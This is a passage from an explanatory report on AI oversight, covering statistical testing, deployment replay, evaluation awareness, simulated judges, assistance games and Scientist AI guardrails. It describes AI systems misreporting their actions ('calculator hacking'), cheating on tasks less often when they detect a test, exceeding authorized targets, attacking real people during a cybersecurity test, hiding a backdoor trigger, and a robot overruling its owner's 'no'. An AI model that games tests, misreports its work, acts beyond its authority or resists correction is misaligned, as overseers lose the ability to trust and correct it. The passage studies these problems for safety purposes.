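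But the theorem still allows a checker that never accepts an unsafe program and rejects some safe ones. Part of Linux already works this way, accepting small extension programs only if it can prove them safe. If an AI system has to supply a proof with each program, it can't get a program accepted by making its safety hard to determine, because the checker rejects any program without a valid proof. The drawback is that when the AI system can't prove the best plan safe, its users have to accept a worse plan or wait for a better prover.

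## Simulating deployments and human judges

When developers can't prove that an AI system is safe, they can run it many times in a simulated deployment and count its failures. How useful the count is depends on how many trials they can run and how closely the simulation resembles real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, a tester who has seen no failures can rule out that value with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = ln(20), or about 3, so the highest failure rate the tester can't rule out is

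p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, after 300 trials without a failure we can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in a hundred uses. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion uses, we need three billion trials without a failure. If one trial fails, we need about 4.7 billion in total. Even then, a system with a billion uses a day could fail about once a day.

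Engineers have long used this arithmetic to argue that testing can't establish very high reliability. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that is allowed to fail only about once in a billion hours. Three billion hours of testing would take one computer about 342,000 years and 10,000 computers about 34 years. One proposed shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and multiply their failure probabilities. This works only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that establishing independence would take an equally infeasible number of trials.

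Kalra and Paddock (2016) made a similar argument about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organization RAND. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same fleet would need about 400 years to measure its death rate to within 20%.

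These tests were slow because aircraft and cars operate in real time, but a chatbot can answer millions of test questions in parallel. At the 2026 price used earlier, 0.4 cents for a 2,000-token answer, three billion answers cost $12 million, and having a second model grade them might cost about as much again. A large developer can afford this. But if each trial is an agent task that takes a million tokens, three billion trials cost $6 billion before grading. If prices fall 3- to 10-fold a year, that would drop to $12 million in about three to six years.

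The grader has to be extremely reliable too. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, three billion trials produce 30,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 1,500 hours. If it misses half of the real failures, developers need twice as many trials for the same assurance, and they may not know what share it misses.

Testers can run fewer trials if they know where failures happen. Suppose a failure is possible only when an agent has an administrator's password, which is true in one task out of a thousand. A failure rate of one in a billion over all tasks is then one in a million over these tasks, so three million trials of them are enough. This reduction is valid only if the failure can't happen in other tasks.

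### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that records only whether an answer was acceptable wastes information, because some acceptable answers came much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to that query with the unwanted behavior. A model that refuses a query almost every time may still give a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts.

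Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues found that this growth is fairly regular. If p is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

−log p ≈ C × n^(−c)

where C and c are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. A tenfold increase in n has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will exceed 10^−2 and one in 100,000 will exceed 10^−1. A developer who has tested 1,000 queries without seeing a single failure can then expect that, among 100,000 users' queries, the worst will succeed about one time in ten.

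To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence.

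Even an estimate that is off by a factor of ten is useful here, because the alternative is to know only that nothing has gone wrong yet. But the method saves less computation than it seems to. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. Estimating the probability of harmful instructions in any form required 100 to 500 sampled answers for each query.

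The largest deployments in these experiments were a thousand times bigger than the test sets and drew queries from the same source. Going from a million trials to three billion would be a similar jump, but the forecast would rely on the tail staying regular in a range nobody has checked. Real users also change their behavior as they learn what a model can do. The mechanistic estimates discussed earlier would avoid this extrapolation.

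### Replaying real conversations

A developer can get realistic queries from its own records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for models in its GPT-5 series. The researchers took random ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates of misbehavior. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

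OpenAI's usual safety tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The replays correctly predicted whether misbehavior would rise or fall in 92% of the cases where its real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. These figures cover only the kinds of misbehavior that both methods measured. Across all 20 kinds, the replays were right 84% of the time.

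Predicting the size of each rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed substantially, and developers most need a forecast when rates change. The worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched for the answer. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2.

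Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the real one, such as the software that ran the model. Using conversations from an older model caused smaller errors, at most about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed what they think was the main fault, so forecasts may improve without more computation. In a retrospective check, they also found that the replays would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. Calculator hacking was the only important new kind of misbehavior they know of from this period, so this one success is weak evidence of how many others the method would catch.

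Replaying also works less well for rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a million conversations probably won't include a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, as in the password example. But old conversations can't reveal failures that depend on abilities or tools only the new model has.

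Because outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still small enough for outsiders to roughly check a company's claims.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files, databases and other systems. Letting an untested model act on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, and building exact copies is often impractical. The workflow in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which tests customer-service agents, replaces any tool that could change something with a program that returns made-up but correctly formatted responses. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes and has caught real faults, including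 a server that lacked the software for reading the agent's tool calls. The workflow doesn't test delays, stored data or the actual effects of the agent's actions.

Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 programming tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original record of each task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to say which was real. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the judging model chose the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of it, the judging model did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

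This result is impressive, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the model that tried to detect the simulation. A more capable agent may notice inconsistencies that GPT-5.4 can't. The original record is also less useful when the new agent takes a different path from the old one, as it may well do when it tries something dangerous.

OpenAI has since used simulation in deciding whether to release a model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. For any kind of failure that never appeared, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its rate of about one in 18,000 tasks. A busy company could run that many tasks quickly. The limit also assumes that the agent behaved in the simulation as it would have in real work.

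### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes a test, and it may then behave differently. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2:

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model reasons about how others will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
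| The model explicitly reasons that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

On all three measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Traditional tests are easy to recognize because many look like exam questions or require a file called solution.py. Replays remove such clues but may leave others. For example, a capable model might notice that the earlier replies in a conversation, which its predecessor wrote, aren't its own.

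If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, running more trials doesn't correct the measured failure rate. More trials bring the measured rate closer to the true rate in the simulation, but they don't reduce the difference between that rate and the rate in real use.

Suppose a model recognizes a fraction a of the simulated tasks as tests and never fails on those, but fails at its normal rate on the rest. Only (1 − a)n of the n trials then provide any information, so the rule of three becomes

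p ≈ 3/((1 − a)n)

If the model recognizes 99% of the tests, showing that its failure rate is below one in a billion takes 300 billion trials, instead of the three billion needed if it recognizes none. If it recognizes all of them, no number of trials is enough. Developers don't know what fraction of tests the model recognizes, and they can't estimate it just by counting how often the model says it is being tested, since it may notice without saying so.

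An informal experiment shows how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Ten thousand runs of Fable 5.2 with that sentence would measure the 7% rate to within about half a percentage point, but the rate without the sentence was almost five times as high.

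peralice calls the results very tentative. They come from one environment, and an explicit statement is a much stronger hint than most tests contain. The model may also have read the sentence as an instruction to follow the rules. But even then, the wording of a test would have changed the behavior it was supposed to measure.

OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the summary of the GPT-6.2 system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores indicate a loss of ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them. He also thinks it safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognize tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes beyond the evidence, since the replays of ordinary conversations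 suggest that some tests can be hard to tell from real use.

Perfect scores are especially hard to interpret. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time when given a very difficult or impossible task, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI later added to the system card's discussion of limitations that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether models would continue an act of sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did, but AISI also advises caution, because models are increasingly aware of being evaluated and it tested a limited range of behavior.

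A model that believes it is in a test can also behave worse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which some agents with access to the open internet took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI couldn't determine how far the agents believed their surroundings were fictional. When it later replayed the situation, telling the model that the target was a real person didn't make attacks less frequent. Newer models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test, so their improvement could come from better values, better recognition of tests or both.

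In the worst case, a model misbehaves only when given evidence that no tester can fake. For example, it could behave well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but a tester who doesn't know them can't include them in a simulation. Such a model would pass every simulated test and could still misbehave after someone published the factors. Testing alone therefore can't rule out this kind of failure, and researchers would need another method, such as examining the network's internals, to detect the hidden condition.

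### Defining good outcomes by a simulated deliberation

Simulation could also provide the human judgment that oversight lacks. Paul Christiano proposed an extreme version of this in a 2012 essay on indirect normativity, which means specifying how to find out what is good instead of listing what is good. Under his proposal, an AI system should aim for whatever a particular person would endorse after thinking about it for as long as they liked.

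The proposal requires a large amount of data about a person, such as brain scans and records of behavior. A mathematical definition represents the person by the model that best explains this data. It places the simulated person in a comfortable virtual environment with an enormously powerful computer, where they can study, run experiments and consult copies of themselves for thousands of years. At the end, they write a rule that assigns a score to every possible outcome, and the AI system tries to achieve a high score. HCH, which Christiano proposed four years later, replaces this long deliberation with a tree of people who each think briefly.

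The AI system only has to make good guesses about the simulation's result, so the compute needed for the full deliberation is not the obstacle. The definition fixes an answer whether or not anyone runs the simulation, just as the rules of arithmetic fix the trillionth digit of pi. The system could be confident, for instance, that the person wouldn't end up favoring human extinction. As models become better at predicting people's considered judgments, their guesses should improve.

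One obstacle is that many models can explain a finite set of data about a person and still disagree about what the person would do after a thousand years in a virtual world. Christiano later warned that the models that best predict such data might even include some in which another intelligent agent fakes the person's behavior to gain influence over the result. More data would rule out some of these models but could never include the long deliberation itself.

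The idea also assumes that long reflection improves judgment, but people who think alone for years sometimes become obsessed rather than wiser. A simulated person might talk themselves into a strange ideology, or use the powerful computer to build an AI system that manipulates them. They could also reach a different final rule if they started in a different mood or read the books in a different order. These limits are conceptual and would remain even with a perfect copy of the person. We could shorten the deliberation or require many simulated people to agree, but someone would have to decide how long it should last and whom to include.

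### Language models as stand-ins for individuals

A cheaper approach is to have a language model predict what a particular person would say. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) did this for 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. To imitate a person, the researchers gave a language model the full transcript of that person's interview and asked it to answer new questions as they would.

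The participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and answered them again two weeks later. Their second answers matched their first 81% of the time, while the stand-ins matched the first answers 69% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the paper's main result, that the stand-ins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Stand-ins given only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored about 71% on the same scale, so the interviews improved accuracy. The interviews also reduced the gaps in accuracy between political and racial groups.

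The stand-ins did worse at predicting behavior, scoring only 66% on a similar scale in economic games where participants decided how to share money or whether to trust a stranger. Even on the survey, where they scored 85%, the stand-ins gave a different answer from the person on almost a third of the questions.

Later tests were less encouraging. In a 2025 study, Peng, Toubia and colleagues compared real people with "digital twins", stand-ins based on each person's earlier answers to hundreds of questions. Across 19 new experiments with 164 measured outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. Detailed personal data helped predict who would give higher or lower answers than others, but did little to help predict anyone's exact answer. The twins' answers also varied less than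 real people's, and were more accurate for people who were better educated, richer or politically moderate.

The two studies measure different things, which explains part of the gap. A stand-in can match many survey answers because most people answer some questions the same way, whereas a correlation measures only how well it predicts the differences between people. The survey was also old and well known, so the model's training data probably included a great deal about it. The new experiments are more relevant to oversight, because developers want judgments on questions that nobody has answered yet.

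The computation is affordable. A two-hour interview is roughly 9,000 tokens, so at $2 per million tokens, having a model standing in for the interviewee read it before each verdict costs about 2 cents. The 76,800 verdicts in a training run like Lyu and colleagues' would cost about $1,400, whereas one person would need nearly two years of working time to give them. The interview also takes only two hours from each person whose judgment developers want.

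But a policy can learn to exploit a stand-in that supplies rewards, as it can any imitation judge. This gets worse when the stand-ins disagree less than real people do. If a real panel would split 60 to 40 on an answer and the stand-ins split 95 to 5, the policy learns to ignore a large minority. If the stand-ins are less accurate for poorer or less educated people, the rewards would systematically favor everyone else. Better models can reduce both problems, but even a perfect copy of Wen and colleagues' evaluators would accept the same convincing but wrong programs, because it would copy their mistakes too.

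Simulated judges are more useful when real people check the results. For example, developers could use them to find questions on which a panel is likely to disagree, then ask the real panel only those questions. They could also compare a random sample of the simulated verdicts with real ones throughout training, which would show whether the policy had begun to exploit differences between the simulated and real judges.

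### Whole-brain emulation

A whole-brain emulation would copy the person instead of predicting their answers. Researchers would map the person's brain in enough detail to run a computer model that works the same way, and the model should then reason, remember and judge as the person did. Unlike a language model, it wouldn't depend on the person's answers resembling training data.

The amount of computation depends on how much detail matters, which neuroscientists don't know. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, gave estimates for running one human brain in real time. The last column converts them into processors that each perform 10^15 operations a second, ignoring the time needed to move data between them:

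| What the model has to include | Operations per second | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 10 million |
| Chemical reactions within each neuron | 10^25 | 10 billion |

If the first level is enough, large companies already have the computing power. If the second is necessary, each emulated person would take ten million processors. If computing power per dollar keeps improving at the current rate of about 49% a year, that much computing power would fall to today's price of 1,000 processors in 23 years. Long deliberations would need more computing. At the first level, a million processors running one person at a thousand times normal speed would take a year to simulate a thousand years of thought.

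Measurement is much further behind. In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of about one cubic millimeter of human cortex, containing some 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The images took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, so images of the same quality would fill about 1.7 billion terabytes. Researchers have to cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, so they could image a whole brain this way only after the person had died. Software traces the neurons through the slices, but people still have to correct its mistakes.

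A map of the connections also leaves out much of what a model needs, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, yet no emulation reproduces everything the worm does. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reassesses the field since the 2008 roadmap. It treats recording the activity of living brains, mapping their structure, and combining the two in a working model as three separate tasks.

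In 2024 researchers completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A simple model built from it correctly predicted which neurons take part in tasting sugar and starting to feed, even though every neuron in the model followed the same rule. This is some evidence that the level in the table that needs the least compute might be enough for certain behaviors. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and a judge needs memories and values as well as reflexes. AI may speed up tracing neurons, but researchers would still have to image the whole brain under a microscope.

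### Authority and harm

If a simulation always gave the answer that the real person would have given, its verdict would be excellent evidence of what that person thinks, but it might not have the person's authority. A hospital that can predict with 99% accuracy which patients would agree to an operation still has to ask them. Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to John Rawls's theory of justice in 1973, arguing that an agreement people would have made in an imagined situation doesn't bind them, because they never made it.

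Long deliberation makes the problem harder. Several philosophers have defined a person's good as what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that gaining all this knowledge might change a person so much that their actual self would have no reason to defer to the informed one. Her objection also applies to a simulated person who has spent a thousand years with a giant computer. If they conclude that friendship is worthless, this could be a discovery or a sign that something went wrong, and we can't tell which from the simulation.

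Defenders can reply that authority matters less when the alternative is an AI system that follows a crude reward, since a simulated verdict can be a better guide than that reward without binding anyone. The simulated person could also explain their reasons to living people, who could accept or reject them. This would restore consent only for questions that living people can understand, and oversight most needs help with the questions they can't.

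Emulating a human judge could also wrong the emulation. If an emulated brain works like a biological one, it may well be conscious, and many philosophers think it would then have the same moral claims as anyone else. Anders Sandberg argued in 2014 that researchers should assume an emulation can feel whatever the original could, unless they have evidence that it can't. The original person's consent wouldn't clearly cover the copy, which would have to live with the consequences.

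The oversight methods described earlier would be hard to carry out on these terms. Staffing a question tree with emulated people would mean creating 11,111 copies of someone, asking each for a few minutes of work and then deleting them. Questioning a saved copy of a debater, as Barnes and Christiano's rules allow, would mean restarting a person who doesn't know what has happened since the copy was saved. Even Christiano's 2012 definition, which nobody has to run, could lead an AI system to simulate people in detail to improve its guesses. Developers could offer an emulated judge pay, rest and the right to refuse, but the judge would then be another person whose time is limited and whom they can't copy at will.

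## AI that reasons explicitly about uncertain goals and hypotheses

Simulated and emulated judges would supply more human judgment. An AI system could also make better use of the judgment it already gets, by tracking how uncertain it still is and holding back where a mistake would be serious. Two proposals use probabilities to represent this uncertainty. In assistance games the system is uncertain about what a person wants, while in Scientist AI it is uncertain about how the world works, and therefore about which actions would cause harm. No computer could calculate the ideal behavior exactly in either case, so developers have to rely on approximations.

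### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this reward depend on a hidden goal, θ, as well as on what the two players do. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for every possible θ and revises them as it observes the human's actions. The robot learns to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own. For example, a robot that sees someone drink coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for them.

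Suppose a robot is tidying an office and finds a stack of papers. It is 80% sure that the owner wants them thrown away, in which case throwing them away gains 10 points. If the owner still needs them, throwing them away loses 60 points. On average, throwing them away is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 points, and leaving them is worth 0. If a question takes up 1 point of the owner's time and the robot follows the answer, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 points. The robot therefore asks, although nobody programmed it to ask. If the owner is about to sort the papers anyway, waiting to see what they do with them is even better, because waiting loses almost no points.

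The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ points and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that staples are better and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.9 points. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 points, but the robot can infer that the two are worth about the same. It then makes 50 of each, and the total rises to 51. Earlier methods for learning goals from behavior assumed that people act as if the robot weren't there, which rules out this kind of teaching.

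### Why nobody can solve large games exactly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best strategies for both players is equivalent to solving a planning problem for a single coordinator. At each step, the coordinator picks a rule that specifies the human's action under every possible goal. If the human has 5 possible actions, there are 5^10 such rules for 10 goals, or about 9.8 million, and about 95 trillion for 20 goals.

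*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed this exponential factor. Because the human knows the goal, the planner can work out the best human action for each goal separately, which takes 100 comparisons per robot action instead of 95 trillion. But the planner still has to decide what the robot should do for every set of probabilities the robot might assign to the goals. With 20 goals, there are about 20 million such sets even if every probability is a multiple of 10%. Experiments before 2025 used fewer than 20 goals.

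### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The site has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which can hold one of ten block types, including air. The assistant sees what the person builds and can also place or remove blocks. Both players gain a point for each change that brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose one for each change that takes it further away.

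No computer could store a probability for each of 10^400 houses. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict which block belongs at each position, which takes only 11,000 probabilities. Because the reward scores each block separately, these are enough to estimate the value of placing any block. The network also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how many points remain to be earned. A search like the one in AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing the assistant's next action. The network then learns to choose the same actions as the search.

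PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did much worse than AssistanceZero because it had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from the reward alone. Most blocks that the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of many tuned versions, which earned points only for blocks it placed itself, built 7.2% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant this way could be dangerous, since it could gain by stopping the person from building and earning the points itself.

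They also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation, using a more realistic simulated person:

| Assistant | Blocks the person places or removes | Share of the house the assistant builds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person will do next and does it | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

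Then 16 people each built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with the better imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed the others like them.

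The trial is good evidence that an assistant can be useful without exact inference. The overhead is also modest, at least after training, because the assistant did no worse with the search switched off. But the task was an easy test of alignment, because the houses came from the same collection as those used in training and the reward was an exact count of blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, because a human judge could hardly tell whether a single step to the left was helpful.

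They suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another, which is given the task, would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. This would encourage the assistant to ask clarifying questions and reduce the reward for fooling the user. But the reward would come from the judge, so the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's errors, as in the reward hacking described earlier.

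### Wrong models of people

To learn from what people do, an assistant needs a model of how their goals lead to their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several such models. Simulated people who planned almost perfectly finished 96% to 97% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. A network trained to imitate 18 recorded building sessions predicted people's actions well but built only 17% in that time. A model that combined imitation with planning built 44%. Assistants trained with the near-perfect planners did worst when working with other simulated people.

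Better data fixed much of this problem, and Malik and colleagues' method doesn't require the human to be rational. But watching a person can't reveal every error in a model of that person. Someone who smokes may want to smoke, or may want to quit and keep failing. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behavior alone doesn't separate people's goals from their mistakes, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. An assistant can consider several models of the person and ask questions to choose between them. But the answers are also behavior, so the assistant still needs an assumption about when people answer reliably. This conceptual limit matters little for building houses but a great deal for questions on which people are often confused about what they want.

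### When the assistant is sure enough to stop asking

If the tidying robot becomes 99% sure that the owner wants the papers gone, throwing them away is worth 9.3 points on average and asking is worth 8.9, so it stops asking. Now suppose the owner sees what is happening and says no, and the robot's model assumes that people answer such questions wrongly 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the owner really wants the papers gone is still

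(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 92%

Throwing the papers away is still worth about 4 points, so the robot overrules the owner. But if people actually give wrong answers only 1% of the time, the correct probability is 50% and doing so is worth −25 points. In that case, the robot disobeys because it overestimates how often people give wrong answers.

An assistant that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it judges that the drawbacks of further correction outweigh the benefits. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip game has a final phase like this, in which the robot gets no more feedback and maximizes reward under its average estimate of θ. More compute would let the robot calculate its probabilities more exactly, but wouldn't correct the model they come from.

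One reply is that if the robot's probabilities are right, overruling the owner serves the owner best on average. Another is that people's goals change, so a good model would never become certain. Both replies hold only if the model is good, but people need to be able to stop the robot when its model is bad. Developers could add a rule that the robot must always obey a command to stop, however sure it is. That would help, but the robot's reason to obey would then come from the added rule, and developers would need some other way to make sure training instills that rule.

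### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is an attempt to build a system with no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the proposal, also suggests using Scientist AI as a research tool for building smarter AI more safely.

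The central part is a Predictor, which receives a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes how it would be trained. A program first labels measurements, mathematical proofs and the output of executed code as facts, and everything else as a record that a particular source made a claim. The Predictor then has to estimate whether each claim is true as part of explaining why the source made it. By contrast, a language model learns to continue texts as their authors would, and may learn to imitate the authors' goals as well.

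A predictor might also make its forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly on purpose. To remove any such incentive, nothing in the Predictor's training may depend on the effects of its answers. It learns only from a fixed dataset, and later events can enter only as ordinary data for a new training run.

Separate program code uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the code gets the Predictor's estimates of how likely harm is if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that telling the user this would cause harm, so the guardrail withholds the answer. The guardrail could check the actions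 of a separate AI agent in the same way, much like the verifier in guaranteed safe AI.

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how such a guardrail could limit risk without knowing which theory of the world is true. Averaging the theories' predictions is risky because the true theory may be in the minority. Always using the most pessimistic prediction is safe but would block almost everything. The paper's guardrail instead multiplies each theory's probability given the data by the risk it predicts. It picks the theory with the highest result and uses that theory's prediction as its limit on the risk.

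For example, suppose three theories disagree about an action:

| Theory | Predicted risk of harm | Weight early on | Weight × risk | Weight after more data | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 60% | 0.6% | 98% | 0.98% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 6% | 1.9% | 0.38% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 9% | 0.1% | 0.09% |

Early on, the guardrail uses theory C, which puts the risk at 90%. After more data it switches to theory A, which puts the risk at 1%. If C is true and the data happened to be misleading, 1% is a disastrous underestimate. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent observations, such errors eventually stop because the true theory's weight approaches 100%. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes.

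How quickly the true theory overtakes a rival depends on how much their predictions differ. Each observation adds, on average, a fixed amount to the natural logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's probability and the rival's. If the true theory starts out a million times less probable and gains 0.01 per observation, it catches up after about 1,400 observations. It would need about ten million if the theories disagreed only about a catastrophe that the true theory expects once in a million observations and the rival once in ten million. If they disagree only about harm that nobody can observe, no amount of data will show which is right. Fortunately, many theories of rare disasters also make predictions about ordinary events, so people can test them without a disaster, as chemists can with theories of explosions.

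### Theories that the prior leaves out

The proof also requires that the system give the true theory some probability from the start, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. If the true theory is missing, the probability shifts to the available theories that come closest to it on the observed data. Suppose a chemical is harmless up to some dose and deadly above it, but the system considers only theories in which harm is proportional to dose. If every dose in the data is below the threshold, the system becomes increasingly confident that the chemical is harmless at any dose, and no amount of computation corrects this.

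*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) replies that the Predictor can consider every theory that anyone could write down in language, mathematics or code, and start with more confidence in shorter ones. This largely answers the objection in principle. A theory that takes 1,000 more bits to write than its rival starts out about 10^301 times less probable, but if it gains 0.01 nats per observation, it catches up after about 69,000 observations. Finding that theory is difficult because there are 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits, and an exact calculation would have to weigh them all. A neural network may find good theories without doing so, as scientists do, but there is no guarantee that it hasn't missed the one that predicts a disaster.

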